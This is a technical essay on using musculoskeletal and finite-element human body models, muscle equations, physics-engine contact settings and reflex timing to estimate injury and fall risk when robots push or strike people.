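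Finite-element models are slow to run mainly because they need very short time steps. Each step must be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element. *Development of SAFER HBM v11* (Iraeus, Brynskog and colleagues, 2024) describes a finite-element body for crash research designed to run at steps of 0.5 microseconds, in which sound travels about 1.5 millimetres through dense bone. At that step length, simulating a 100-millisecond blow takes 200,000 steps, each covering every element in the body. A musculoskeletal model can take 2-millisecond steps, so it needs 50 for the same blow.

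*Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (Wei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one graphics card ran a whole-body model with 700 muscle-tendon units at 7,107 steps per second, nearly three times as fast as 224 processor cores. Even if each step covered only 2 milliseconds, that would be 14 seconds of movement for every second of computing, added up across many simulated bodies. An assessor can therefore try thousands of postures and pushes with a musculoskeletal model, but perhaps only a few dozen with a finite-element one.

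### Which injury needs which model

Bruises and cuts depend on the stress in the skin and the tissue just below it, and only a finite-element model computes that stress. But few assessors will need one for a finger caught in a robot's elbow, because a measuring device and the table of limits are cheaper and usually enough.

A bone breaks when the strain in it becomes too high, so predicting a fracture also requires a finite-element model. So does predicting a torn spleen, or almost any other injury that could happen when a robot falls on someone. Sometimes the assessor can save computation by running a musculoskeletal model of the whole body, then applying the forces that muscles and joints exert on one bone to a finite-element model of that bone alone.

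Sprains, dislocations and torn tendons are the main danger when a robot pulls, lifts or keeps pushing someone. These injuries depend on the loads on joints and tendons, so a musculoskeletal model is the natural choice.

If a nudge makes a person fall, the assessor needs to know how the whole body moves, especially how fast the hip, wrist or head hits the floor. A passive multibody model gives a reasonable estimate for someone who is unconscious or too frail to react. Most people take a step or stretch out a hand, and simulating those reactions requires a model with muscles and a controller for them.

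### Bones, joints and muscle paths

MS-Human-700 is the most detailed open musculoskeletal model of the whole body. *Self Model for Embodied Intelligence* (Zuo, He et al., 2023) introduced the model, which has 90 rigid segments, 206 joints and 700 muscle-tendon units. It runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that robotics researchers also use to simulate robots, so a humanoid and a person can be modeled in the same simulation.

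Each segment has a shape, a mass and a mass distribution. Most joints are hinges with an axis and a range of motion. Some only slide, because bones also shift against each other. When a knee bends, for example, the thigh bone rolls and glides on the shin bone. A person cannot control such movements separately, so equations tie them to the main joint angles. *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (He, Bakowicz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of the model with 79 joints, 37 of which move independently. Equations determine the other 42, which are in the knees, kneecaps, shoulder girdle and wrists. The paper's simulations lock the hands, leaving 71 joints, 33 of them independent.

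In the model, a muscle-tendon unit is a line that runs from one bone to another and can only pull. Where a muscle attaches over a wide area, the model splits it into several lines, which is why it has 700 units although the body has about 640 muscles. Many muscles also bend around bones, so the model includes spheres and cylinders near the joints for the lines to wrap around.

The path determines the muscle's moment arm, the distance at which it pulls from the joint's axis. In the elbow example this was 4 centimetres. The simulation derives it from the length L of the path and the joint angle q:

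moment arm = −dL ÷ dq

If bending the elbow by 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) shortens a muscle's path by 4 millimetres, the muscle's moment arm is 4 centimetres. The moment arm changes as the joint turns, so the same muscle force produces different torques in different postures.

Much of this anatomy comes from OpenSim, a free simulation program in which research groups have built models of single body regions for nearly two decades. A widely used OpenSim model of walking has 80 muscle-tendon units in the legs and moves the trunk and arms with torques instead of muscles. Zuo and colleagues report that converting such models to MuJoCo makes them run about a hundred times faster. OpenSim can simulate tendons that stretch, which MuJoCo's muscle model omits, so a detailed OpenSim model of one shoulder may still be better for simulating a single slow pull on an arm.

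MyoSuite is a collection of musculoskeletal models for MuJoCo. Its whole-body model, MyoFullBody, has 123 joints, 72 independent movements and 416 muscles (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic*). It has fewer muscles than MS-Human-700, but it has contact surfaces all over the body. He and colleagues found that the public version of MS-Human-700 has none on the arms, hands or chest, so a simulated robot arm would pass through the chest. Wei and colleagues used a version with contact surfaces on the hands. With either version of MS-Human-700, an assessor can apply a force to a chosen point on a bone, but must get the size of that force from a measurement or a lumped-mass model.

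### From a push to torques at the joints

The equation of motion of the whole body is

M(q)·q̈ + c(q, q̇) = Jₘᵀ·fₘ + J꜀ᵀ·f꜀ + τₑₓₜ

Here q lists the joint angles and the position of the pelvis, q̇ their speeds and q̈ their accelerations. M describes how the body's mass is distributed over the joints, and c contains gravity and the centrifugal and Coriolis forces from the segments' motion. The right side contains the causes of movement. The muscles pull with forces fₘ, and multiplying these by the moment arms in Jₘᵀ gives the muscle torque at each joint. The forces f꜀ keep coupled joints moving together and stop each joint at the end of its range. τₑₓₜ is the effect of everything outside the body, including the robot.

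If the robot pushes on one point of the body with a force F, the resulting joint torques are τₑₓₜ = Jᴇᵀ·F. The matrix Jᴇ describes how that point moves when each joint turns. Khatib's formula for a robot's effective mass uses the same kind of matrix, but for the robot's joints instead of the person's. The torque on each joint equals the force times the distance from the joint's axis to the line along which the force acts.

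In the elbow example, the robot's downward push of 100 newtons on the palm produced a torque of 35 newton-metres at the elbow. The shoulder is directly above the elbow, so it is also 35 centimetres from the line of force and the torque there is the same. If the lowest joint of the spine is 5 centimetres further back, the push produces 40 newton-metres at that joint. If the robot instead pushes the hand horizontally backwards with the same force, the line of force runs through the elbow, so the elbow torque drops to zero. The torque at a shoulder 30 centimetres higher is then 30 newton-metres.

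A real robot rarely exerts a constant force, because the force changes as the person gives way. *Embodied Human Simulation for Quantitative Design and Analysis of Interactive Robotics* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates MS-Human-700 and a wearable exoskeleton together. It models the straps as springs with dampers, because rigid connections often produce unrealistic spikes in force when the robot and body move slightly differently. The simulation calculates muscle forces and joint loads while both move. The paper also illustrates the method with a humanoid helping in a household task, but its results are for the exoskeleton.

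### How hard a muscle can pull

MS-Human-700, MyoFullBody and most OpenSim models calculate muscle force with an equation based on work that the physiologist Archibald Hill published in 1938:

F = Fmax · [a · fL(l) · fV(v) + fP(l)]

- Fmax is the force of the fully active muscle when it is held at its best length. It is different for each muscle.
- The activation a runs from 0 for a relaxed muscle to 1 for a fully active one.
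- The factor fL describes how active force depends on the length l of the fibres. It is 1 at the best length and falls towards zero when the fibres are much shorter or longer.
- The factor fV describes the effect of speed v. It is 1 when the length is constant, below 1 when the muscle shortens and above 1 when something stretches it while it is pulling.
- The term fP is the passive resistance of a stretched muscle, which acts like a rubber band. It does not depend on activation, so even a sleeping person's muscles resist once a robot has stretched them far enough.

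A muscle with an Fmax of 600 newtons, half active and at its best length, pulls with 600 × 0.5 = 300 newtons when held still. If it shortens at a speed where fV is 0.6, the force falls to 180 newtons. If a robot jerks the arm straight and fV rises to 1.3, the muscle pulls with 390 newtons, although the person is not trying any harder. A sudden tug from a robot helping someone out of a chair can therefore load a tensed muscle and its tendon more than the person could through their own effort.

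Muscles also need time to respond. The nerve signal u sets a target, and the activation follows it:

da/dt = (u − a) ÷ τ

In MS-Human-700, the time constant τ is 10 milliseconds × (0.5 + 1.5a) while the activation a rises and 40 milliseconds ÷ (0.5 + 1.5a) while it falls. A relaxed muscle that suddenly receives the strongest signal therefore reaches half activation after 6 milliseconds and 90 per cent after 33. A fully active muscle takes 94 milliseconds to relax to 10 per cent. Before either change begins, the nerves need time to detect the contact and send the signal. In a kick that stops within 40 milliseconds, the muscles therefore act mostly with the tension they had when the foot arrived, and the assessor has to decide what that tension was.

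### Many muscle patterns for one torque

The elbow example treated the muscles that bend the elbow as one. There are several, and the simplest way to see the consequences is to use two. Suppose the biceps pulls 5 centimetres from the axis and can exert 600 newtons, while the brachialis, the muscle beneath it, pulls at 3 centimetres and can exert 900. Together they have to produce 35 newton-metres:

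0.05 × biceps + 0.03 × brachialis = 35

This is one equation with two unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. The table lists four, in newtons, again ignoring the weight of the forearm.

| How the muscles share the work | Biceps | Brachialis | Load on the elbow joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biceps does as much as it can | 600 | 167 | 667 |
| Smallest sum of squared forces | 515 | 309 | 724 |
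| Smallest sum of squared efforts | 387 | 522 | 809 |
| Brachialis does as much as it can | 160 | 900 | 960 |

The posture, the push and the torque are the same in every row, but the joint load varies by more than 40 per cent. MS-Human-700 has 700 unknown forces and far fewer equations.

Wei and colleagues trained controllers to make MS-Human-700, a whole-body model, walk like one recorded man. Some had to imitate only his movement, others also had to save effort, and a third group had to match the electrical activity measured in ten of his muscle groups. The three groups used the muscles in clearly different patterns, but their joint angles were almost the same and their ground forces matched the measured ones about equally well. So filming a person, or even measuring ground forces with a force plate, does not reveal how they use their muscles.

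To get a single answer, most programs choose the pattern that minimizes a chosen quantity. The third row of the table is a common choice, where effort is each muscle's force divided by its maximum. This rule spreads the work according to strength, which makes sense if people move in ways that avoid tiring. It suits practised, calm movements but not a frightened person, because tensing the triceps against the biceps takes effort without helping to hold the arm. In this example the rule would always leave the triceps slack, so the calculated joint load would be too low for anyone who stiffens when a robot touches them.

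Imamura, Ayusawa and Yoshida, in *Risk Estimation for Intervertebral Disc Pressure through Musculoskeletal Joint Reaction Force Simulation*, offer a way round this by adding the load on a chosen joint to the function that the program minimizes. Penalizing the load gives muscle forces that spare the joint, while rewarding it gives forces that squeeze the joint, as when a person braces for an impact. They tried this on a recording of someone lifting and lowering a package with 2.5 kilograms in each hand, using a model with 360 muscles and other wires. Throughout the movement, the calculated compression of the lowest spinal disc was higher than the usual estimate in the bracing case and lower in the sparing case.

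Imamura and colleagues expect the true load to lie between the two results, which seems reasonable, but neither result is a strict limit. Both depend on the weight given to joint load in the cost function. The team chose a weight that kept joint torque errors within 10 per cent for a simple bend of the waist, and a higher weight would have given a wider range with larger errors. A range is still more useful to an assessor than a single figure that assumes everyone is calm.

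The method, called inverse dynamics, also requires a recording of the movement, because it works backwards from the recorded motion and external forces to the torques and then to the muscles. No recording exists of an accident that has not happened, so the simulation has to run forwards, from nerve signals to movement, and it needs 700 signals at every moment. Recent work trains a neural network to supply these signals, and He and colleagues cut its training time on one graphics card from 3.9 hours to 6.3 minutes.

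### Fitting the model to a person

MS-Human-700 is 1.735 metres tall and weighs 60 kilograms. Wei and colleagues avoided scaling it by choosing the man closest to it in height and weight from a set of 120. An assessor cannot choose who will stand next to the robot, so may have to scale the model.

The usual way to scale a model to a person is to measure distances between landmarks on the body, such as the elbow and the wrist, and scale each segment by the ratio of the measured distance to the same distance in the model. The muscle attachments move with the bones. The segments then get new masses, and the muscles get new maximum forces.

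Scaling every length in an adult model by a factor s scales areas by s² and volumes by s³. Muscle force depends on the muscle's cross-section, so it scales by s², and torque scales by s³ because the moment arms also shorten. For a child of 1.10 metres, s is 0.63, so the scaled model weighs about 15 kilograms and has a quarter of the adult's torque. A real child of that height weighs about 18 kilograms and has a proportionally larger head, so the scaled model has the wrong total mass and mass distribution.

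Strength is harder to scale than size, because two people with the same skeleton can have very different muscles. A muscle's maximum force is roughly proportional to its physiological cross-section, which is its volume divided by the length of its fibres, with a correction for fibres that run at an angle. In *Construction of Musculoskeletal Simulation for Shoulder Complex with Ligaments*, Sahara, Miki and colleagues (2024) used this relation to set the strength of 20 muscles in each shoulder from an anatomical atlas, multiplying each cross-section by 59 newtons per square centimetre (the paper gives the unit as pascals, evidently by mistake).

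Some of the resulting muscle strengths are implausible. The platysma, a thin sheet of muscle under the skin of the neck, has a maximum force of 799 newtons, while the middle part of the deltoid, which lifts the arm sideways, has 32. The simulated arm still rose through a normal range of movement, so realistic motion is weak evidence that a model's muscle strengths are correct.

A laboratory can get better estimates by scanning a person's muscles or measuring how hard they can push and pull. That is feasible for one patient in rehabilitation, but not for every visitor to a shopping centre. Cardona and colleagues want models that adapt to each user while the robot works, but an assessor has to decide before the robot starts. The practical choice is to run the model for several bodies, including a small, weak one.

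### What rigid bones and lines of muscle leave out

A musculoskeletal model has no skin or fat, so nothing cushions a blow or spreads it over an area. It has no organs, and its bones cannot bend or break. A simulated kick to the stomach of MS-Human-700 would push the trunk backwards but would not show whether the spleen was injured. Wei and colleagues name rigid segments as a weakness even for modelling the force between foot and floor, and contact between a robot's knuckles and a person's ribs is harder to represent.

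Most of these models also lack ligaments, the bands that hold bones together. When a robot forces the model's elbow past straight, a built-in stop resists the motion. In a real elbow, ligaments and bone resist it until something tears, but the model's stop never fails. An assessor can compare the torque on the stop with the torque that injures a real elbow, which has to come from separate experiments.

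Sahara and colleagues added ligaments to their shoulder model as elastic wires. Without them, the shoulder blade moved closer to the spine when the model raised its arm, and both the shoulder blade and the collarbone wobbled more. But the joints are ball joints whose centres cannot shift, so the shoulder cannot dislocate, with or without ligaments. Here too, the model can only calculate the force on the joint, and the assessor has to judge whether that force would have dislocated it.

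The models also simplify muscles. Li and colleagues note that Hill-type models often treat tendons as inelastic and ignore the angle at which fibres meet the tendon, and that their results depend heavily on the length at which each tendon goes slack. A real tendon stretches when a robot tugs on an arm, which softens the load on the muscle, so a model with inelastic tendons probably exaggerates the effect of short, sharp pulls. Wei and colleagues add that the muscles in their model do not tire, so a simulated nurse could brace against a robot indefinitely without weakening.

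Small errors can also go unnoticed in such large models. The equations that tie the joints of the left knee together changed sign between two versions of MyoFullBody. He and colleagues found that a controller trained on the older version failed all 108 test movements on the newer one. An assessor who uses one of these models should therefore record its exact version.

### Finite-element bodies with muscles

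Crash researchers started with finite-element models of the body and added muscles to them. Toyota began developing its Total Human Model for Safety, or THUMS, in 1997. Toyota (2019) reports adding detailed bones in 2000, the brain in 2008, internal organs in 2010 and muscles throughout the body in 2015. In 2016 the company added models of children aged 3, 6 and 10, and the six-year-old model is probably the closest existing substitute for the boy in Xinjiang. The latest version appears to be Version 7, which Toyota (2023) describes as having more accurate ribs, spine, pelvis and abdominal organs, and an occupant who can recline, as people may do in self-driving cars. THUMS has been free to use since 2021.

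SAFER HBM comes from Chalmers University of Technology, Volvo Cars and the safety equipment maker Autoliv. It started as an adaptation of Toyota's THUMS, and Version 11, released in December 2024, is the first without any of Toyota's data. The model represents a 45-year-old man who is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 77 kilograms. Its bones have a hard shell and a spongy core, and it includes many ligaments. Iraeus and colleagues used 124 earlier tests on pieces of cadaver spine to relate strain in the spongy bone of the lower spine to fracture risk. The model also predicts rib fractures. The developers had long kept it for their own use, but SAFER (2025), the Swedish traffic safety centre behind it, announced in December 2025 that it was opening the model to users worldwide.

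Its muscles, like those in MS-Human-700, are lines, and they pull on the deformable skeleton. A feedback controller activates the neck and lower back muscles to keep the body upright, so the model can brace before an impact. Iraeus and colleagues compared the model's strength with that of volunteers. Its neck was too strong when bending sideways but about right in other directions, and its lower back was too weak.

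Separate blocks of soft tissue fill the space around these lines and stand for either muscle or fat, because modelling each muscle in three dimensions would have taken too much computing time. The developers had no reliable material for muscle, so they used a stiff form of fat. A more realistic material they had tried made the simulation unstable when the tissue deformed strongly. As a result, tensing a muscle pulls on the bones but does not harden the flesh. If a robot strikes a braced thigh, the model's prediction of how the force spreads will probably be wrong, even if the forces on the hip are right.

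Scaling a model to a different body is possible but laborious. Iraeus et al. (2023) reshaped the mesh of an earlier version and reduced the cross-section of its muscles to represent an average-sized woman. In simulated braking and swerving, the resulting model yielded slightly more than volunteers did.

SAFER HBM was built to model people in car seats. The Fraunhofer-Chalmers Center, which is bringing it to market, suggests extending it to pedestrians, cyclists and other high-load situations, which could include a robot's arm hitting someone's ribs at full speed. The model is currently less suited to a robot pulling someone up by the arm, because that load goes through the shoulder. Larsson, Fice and colleagues (2026) have developed a controller for the shoulder muscles but had not yet tested it in a full-body model. A musculoskeletal model is more practical for this case, if someone can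 supply the signals for its muscles.

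## Simulating the contact and the person's reaction

The muscle signals a simulated person needs depend on what the robot does, and the robot's force depends on how the person moves, so the assessor has to simulate both together. The result then depends on details that a hand calculation can ignore, above all how the physics engine represents the contact.

### The surfaces that touch

A physics engine needs a shape for every body part that might touch something. An accurate skin surface would slow the simulation, so most models wrap the bones in simple solids. *DiffNeuSim* (Son and Song, 2026) presents a simulator whose human body has 356 muscles and uses 68 capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) and 19 ellipsoids for contact with the floor. The same engine also simulated a side kick by a Unitree G1, the type of robot that kicked the boy in Xinjiang. That test only checked the engine against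 MuJoCo and included no simulated person, but the engine has now simulated both a human body and a kicking robot.

Two rigid capsules meet at a single point, so the engine calculates a force but no pressure. With the same contact settings, a metal edge and a padded forearm give the same result. An assessor who needs the pressure has to measure it or divide the force by an estimated contact area.

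Some researchers simplify much further. *ContactRL* (2025) trains a robot arm on a task that involves touching a person's hand, and it models the hand as a flat plate weighing 0.5 kilograms because a whole body would have slowed the training. The plate is reasonable for teaching a robot to touch gently, but it has no arm behind it, so it cannot represent a hand that the person holds stiff.

He, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, instead gave a simulated patient deformable flesh on the arms and abdomen. They pressed a real robot arm into the forearm and abdomen of a medical training manikin and adjusted the simulated flesh until its force-indentation curves matched the manikin's. They did not measure how the manikin recovered when the arm withdrew, so the tests do not show how much energy the flesh absorbs.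 This hardly matters for slow washing movements, but it does for a blow, because the absorbed energy affects both the peak force and the rebound.

### How the contact settings change the peak force

MuJoCo's documentation describes a contact as a spring with a damper, but by default the user does not set either in newtons. The two settings are a time constant, normally 0.02 seconds, and a damping ratio, normally 1, at which the bodies do not bounce. The engine scales the spring and the damper to the masses that collide. At first touch the spring is still uncompressed, so all the force comes from the damper, and with a damping ratio of 1 this is also the highest force of the whole contact:

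peak force ≈ 2 · m · v ÷ time constant

The spring model gave 302 newtons for the chest strike, with a reduced mass m of 3.64 kilograms and a speed v of 1 metre per second. The table gives results for the same strike in MuJoCo with different time constants. They leave out a small correction that the engine applies in the first millimetre.

| Time constant | Peak force on the chest |
|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 145 newtons |
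| 20 milliseconds (default) | 364 newtons |
| 10 milliseconds | 727 newtons |
| 4 milliseconds | 1,818 newtons |

The robot, the person and the speed are the same in every row, but the first result is about half the transient limit of 280 newtons and the last is more than six times as high. The documentation requires a time constant of at least two time steps, so 4 milliseconds is the shortest allowed with the usual 2-millisecond step. At that setting the engine stops the arm within a single step. The default happens to come fairly close to the spring model, but its force peaks before the chest has compressed at all, which doesn't happen in real tissue.

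MuJoCo also accepts a stiffness and a damping directly, and its documentation recommends this format for fitting a model to measurements, but the stiffness is per kilogram of reduced mass. To reproduce the 25,000 newtons per metre that ISO/TS 15066 gives for the chest at a reduced mass of 3.64 kilograms, the assessor has to enter 25,000 ÷ 3.64 ≈ 6,870. If the robot then locks its arm and walks into the person with its full 35 kilograms, the reduced mass rises to 18.7 kilograms and the same entry makes the chest five times as stiff. At 1 metre per second, the engine would calculate a force of about 1,550 newtons, compared with 683 for a chest of constant stiffness. The assessor can recalculate the entry for every posture, or replace the engine's contact with a separate spring and damper between the two bodies, much as Zuo and colleagues did for the straps of their exoskeleton.

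The time step matters most for light body parts. The force on a free hand peaks after about 4 milliseconds, or two steps of 2 milliseconds. If the peak falls halfway between two steps, the highest recorded value is 7 per cent too low. A step of 1 millisecond reduces this error to less than 2 per cent.

A simulated person can recoil convincingly from a blow even when the force on the chest is several times too high or too low, so watching the movement will not reveal a bad contact setting. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) varied the contact stiffness and damping in three simulators and compared the results with recordings of a tossed cube and of Cassie, a two-legged robot, landing from a jump. MuJoCo reproduced the jump well over a wide range of settings, and changing the stiffness made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the damping alone supplied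 enough force during the impact, which fits the calculation above.

Simulated contact forces can differ from measured ones. In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (2026), a robot's index finger tapped a surface three times in the MuJoCo simulator and three times in reality, with the same commands and motor settings. The two force curves had different shapes and a root-mean-square difference of 5.3 newtons. The test covered only one finger and one sequence of taps, but the difference led the researchers to train their force estimators on real measurements instead of simulated ones.

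Son and Song adjusted the contact under their model's feet to match measurements of the human heel pad, so that the heel sinks in by about 10 millimetres under the full body weight. For their 84-kilogram body, this gives an average stiffness of 83 newtons per millimetre, more than three times that of the chest in ISO/TS 15066. An assessor would have to make a similar adjustment for each body part the robot might touch.

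The contact settings affect the force less when contact lasts. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the example of a body resting on a surface. A rigid contact carries the body's full weight at once, whereas a soft one carries less at first and lets the body sink in, but both carry the same weight once the movement stops. If a robot leans on someone, the settings mainly affect how far its arm sinks into the person, and the force depends on the robot's weight and motors.

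### The robot's own controller

Unlike a thrown object, a robot arm is still driven by its motors when it hits someone. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore argue that predicting the load from a particular robot requires a model of its controller as well as its mechanics.

As an example of the aggressive feedback they warn about, suppose a controller pulls the robot's hand towards a moving target with the force of a spring of 2,000 newtons per metre. The target moves at 1 metre per second, and a person with their back to a wall is in the way. The hand stops at the chest but the target keeps moving, so the gap between hand and target grows by 1 millimetre every millisecond. Ignoring the few millimetres by which the chest yields, the motors push with 40 newtons after 20 milliseconds, 140 newtons (the limit for lasting contact) after 70, and 200 newtons after 100. Whether the robot stays within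 the limit depends on how soon its software detects the contact and stops the target.

That delay can be measured. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) separated the first impact peak from the clamping force that followed, and timed how long an industrial arm's controller took to report a stop after the force had passed 20 newtons. An assessor can put a measured delay into the simulation, which is safer than assuming that the robot stops at once.

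An unexpected impact can also make the robot push harder. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) explains that when an impact comes earlier or later than planned, the error in the robot's speed jumps, and the motor commands jump with it. Friction and damping in the joints counteract this. According to *Bounded Collision Force by the Sobolev Norm* (2018), predictions of the collision force are good only if the robot model includes enough damping.

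Humanoids usually run two controllers at once. A neural network sets new target joint positions at intervals, and fast motor controllers move the joints toward them. Son and Song's simulated G1 has a control step of 20 milliseconds. The chest strike reaches its peak in 19 milliseconds, so the network could respond at most once before then, and only the joint controllers affect the peak. The simulation should run both controllers at their real rates and use the same software version as the robot, since a later update can change the result.

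### Before the first reflex

In the two-mass model, the force on the body peaks after a quarter of the spring's oscillation:

time to peak = (π ÷ 2) · √(m ÷ k)

For the chest strike this gives 1.57 × √(3.64 ÷ 25,000) ≈ 0.019 seconds, which is faster than the human nervous system can respond. The table compares the calculated peak times with rounded delays measured in reflex and balance experiments.

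| Event | Time after first touch or disturbance |
|---|---|
| Force on a free hand peaks | 4 milliseconds |
| Force on the chest peaks | 19 milliseconds |
| First reflex begins in a stretched arm muscle | 20 to 50 milliseconds |
| Slower reflexes, which partly involve the brain, begin | 50 to 100 milliseconds |
| Calf muscles respond when the floor shifts under a standing person | 70 to 110 milliseconds |
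| Deliberate reaction begins | 100 to 200 milliseconds |
| Foot leaves the floor for a protective step | about 300 milliseconds |

The reflex times mark the first electrical activity in the muscle, and the force builds up some tens of milliseconds later. The slowest blow considered so far, from the locked arm of a 35-kilogram robot, peaks after about 43 milliseconds. Padding that cut the stiffness to a fifth would delay the peak of the ordinary chest strike to 42 milliseconds and lower it from 302 to 135 newtons. A reflex could not build up enough force to change much in either case.

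Rib fractures, bruises and other injuries from the first peak therefore depend on how tense the muscles already were at contact. The assessor can simulate this phase without a muscle controller by setting muscle activation to a constant value and repeating the run for a relaxed, a moderately tense and a fully braced person.

Muscle tension noticeably affects the force at the skin only where the struck part is light. The robot arm in the chest strike would hit a free hand of 0.6 kilograms with about 198 newtons. If the person held their wrist and elbow so stiffly that 3 kilograms moved as one piece, the force would be 359 newtons. Real muscles and tendons stretch, so the actual force lies between these values. In the chest strike, adding the rest of a 75-kilogram body to the chest's 40 kilograms raises the force by only about 2 per cent. Inside the body, tension matters whichever part is struck,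 because it loads the joints.

After the initial contact, the outcome depends on whether the person reacts by pulling a hand away, resisting a long push, or stepping in time to avoid a fall. Only this later phase requires a simulated nervous system.

### What volunteers do when they brace

Most evidence on bracing comes from volunteers on crash sleds, which stop a seat abruptly at low speed. In one study, five men sat relaxed in one test and tensed up for the next, with a speed change of about 5 kilometres per hour. When tense, they moved forward 35 to 70 per cent less on average, depending on the part of the body. Their chests also compressed less under the belt, because their arms and legs passed the load to the steering column and the floor.

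People who are relaxed before an impact tense up during it. In *Occupant Kinetics and Muscle Responses*, Chan, Albert and colleagues (2023) tested small women and average-sized men. Muscle activity and the forces on the seat and other supports changed more in relaxed volunteers than in braced ones. In *Estimating the Effects of Awareness on Neck-Muscle Loading in Frontal Impacts*, volunteers who did not know the impact was coming activated their neck muscles significantly later than those who did, and their heads moved further. *Neck Motion and Injuries of Small Females and Midsize Males* reviews tests in which women's heads moved more than men's, partly because women's neck muscles are weaker.

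The neck is probably at greater risk when the person doesn't expect the contact, as when a robot's arm comes from behind, while the elbow is at greater risk when the person is braced, as in the example with the tensed triceps. An assessor who simulates only one of these states will miss one of the dangers.

The sled results do not transfer directly to robots. A seated volunteer can push against a steering column and a footrest, but a standing person can push only against the floor. The sled also loads the whole body through the body's inertia, whereas a robot strikes one spot. The results support including bracing in a model as a large effect, but they do not show how large it is when a humanoid bumps into someone in a corridor.

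Crash researchers have tried several ways of representing muscle tension in body models. In *Validation of a simplified human body model in relaxed and braced conditions*, feedback controllers set the activation of Hill-type muscles in a simplified finite-element body. *Finite element human body models with active reflexive muscles* describes male and female models whose muscles respond by reflex. A cruder method is to stiffen the flesh. In the simulations in *How muscle stiffness affects human body model behavior*, stiffer thigh and buttock tissue moved less. Stiffening also affected whether and when the model's hands slipped off the steering wheel, so a small change in settings can evidently alter the course of a simulated crash. The researchers attributed the differences in slipping to numerical variation.

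### A gentle push that causes a fall

A standing person stays upright by shifting the centre of pressure, the point under the feet where the floor's upward force acts. Suppose a robot pushes steadily against the chest of a 75-kilogram adult, 1.3 metres above the floor, and the person neither steps nor leans. The push tips them backwards, and their weight of 736 newtons resists. If the centre of pressure can move 10 centimetres towards the heels, the two effects balance when

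force × 1.3 = 736 × 0.10, so force ≈ 57 newtons

A lasting push of more than about 56 newtons will topple the person unless they do something else to keep their balance. That is two fifths of the 140 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows for lasting contact with the chest. The limit is based on evidence about injury to the part of the body under load and was not intended to prevent falls.

The 57-newton figure depends on the assumptions. A push at hip height, 0.9 metres up, would have to reach 82 newtons to have the same effect. A frail person who can use only 5 centimetres can resist 28 newtons. A healthy adult who leans 10 centimetres towards the robot can resist 113 newtons, but may fall forwards if the robot suddenly draws back.

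A short blow is much less likely to cause a fall than its force suggests. A person can absorb a sudden change of speed without stepping if it is smaller than about

shift of the centre of pressure × √(9.81 ÷ height of the centre of mass)

For a distance of 10 centimetres and a centre of mass 1 metre above the ground, this speed is 0.31 metres per second. The chest strike changes the speed of a 75-kilogram body by about 0.1 metres per second, even if the arm bounces off perfectly. A blow can therefore exceed the permitted force without knocking the person over, while a steady push of 60 newtons, well below the limit, can make them fall.

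The fall develops slowly enough for reactions to matter. If the robot pushes with the full 140 newtons and the person immediately shifts their centre of pressure but does nothing else, their centre of mass will be behind their heels after about 0.4 seconds, if the body is modelled as a rigid pole. A healthy adult can probably lift a foot by then, but someone who reacts 0.1 to 0.2 seconds later, or who has a chair behind them, may not be able to. The rigid-pole formula gives the time at which a step becomes necessary, but predicting whether the step succeeds requires a model with muscles and a controller.

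### A simulated walker that recovers from pushes

Zuo and colleagues at Tsinghua University trained such a controller for the 700 muscles of MS-Human-700 in the study that also modelled the exoskeleton. They used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions in simulation and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. The network receives 3,601 numbers describing the joints, the muscles and the target movement, and outputs a signal for each muscle. An algorithm called DynSyn groups muscles that work together, so the network does not have to learn every combination on its own.

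The reward increased as the model followed recorded walking more closely and used less muscle signal, and it included a bonus for staying upright. The recordings were of ten walks by one person. Each training run began at a random moment of a walk and ended early if the model strayed too far from the recording. The researchers applied brief random forces to the trunk and limbs so that the network learned to recover instead of just repeating a movement. Training took about eight hours on one graphics card, with 128 simulations running in parallel.

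The model then walked with an average joint error below 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, compared with the recording. To test its balance, Zuo and colleagues pushed its pelvis forwards or backwards for 0.2 seconds. After pushes of up to 200 newtons, the joint error fell back below 0.05 radians in less than half a second.

A push of 200 newtons for 0.2 seconds changes the speed of a 60-kilogram body by about 0.67 metres per second, twice what a standing person could absorb without taking a step. The model recovers from this using 700 separately controlled muscles, which is impressive, but that does not show that people recover in the same way, because Zuo and colleagues compared the model with its own recording of undisturbed walking, not with people who had been pushed. The model is also rewarded for returning quickly to that recording, whereas a real person might slow down, stagger or grab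 a railing.

The paper describes only one delay in the model's reactions, the time that muscles take to activate. A real person also needs about a tenth of a second before the leg muscles respond. In that time, a 200-newton push speeds up a 60-kilogram body by 0.33 metres per second. An assessor who used this controller to judge falls would therefore probably underestimate the risk of falling. Retraining the network with inputs delayed by 50 to 100 milliseconds would imitate a person better.

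Zuo and colleagues used the walker to improve the exoskeleton. They kept the trained network unchanged and let an optimisation algorithm vary 21 quantities, 12 in the exoskeleton's motor control and nine in its shape, such as the positions of the cuffs. They scored each combination on how much it disturbed the walking, how hard the muscles worked and how high the peak strap forces were. The algorithm tried 300 combinations, taking about ten seconds for each. Varying control and shape together gave a clearly better score than varying either alone. The exoskeleton's joints lined up better with the walker's hip, ankle and elbow joints, and the strap forces fell.

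This part is the most useful for an assessor because it shows that one simulated person can be used to evaluate hundreds of robot designs within an hour. The paper's household task with a humanoid is only an illustration, and neither simulation predicts injury.

Zuo and colleagues list further limits. They trained on one person and one task. They checked mainly the movement, because they found no public recordings of human-robot interaction that include whole-body movement together with muscle activity or ground forces. The model leaves out soft tissue and fatigue, and they say experiments with people are essential before anyone relies on the results. Cardona and colleagues point to studies of two people walking while physically linked as a possible source of data. These studies record how the forces between the two people develop.

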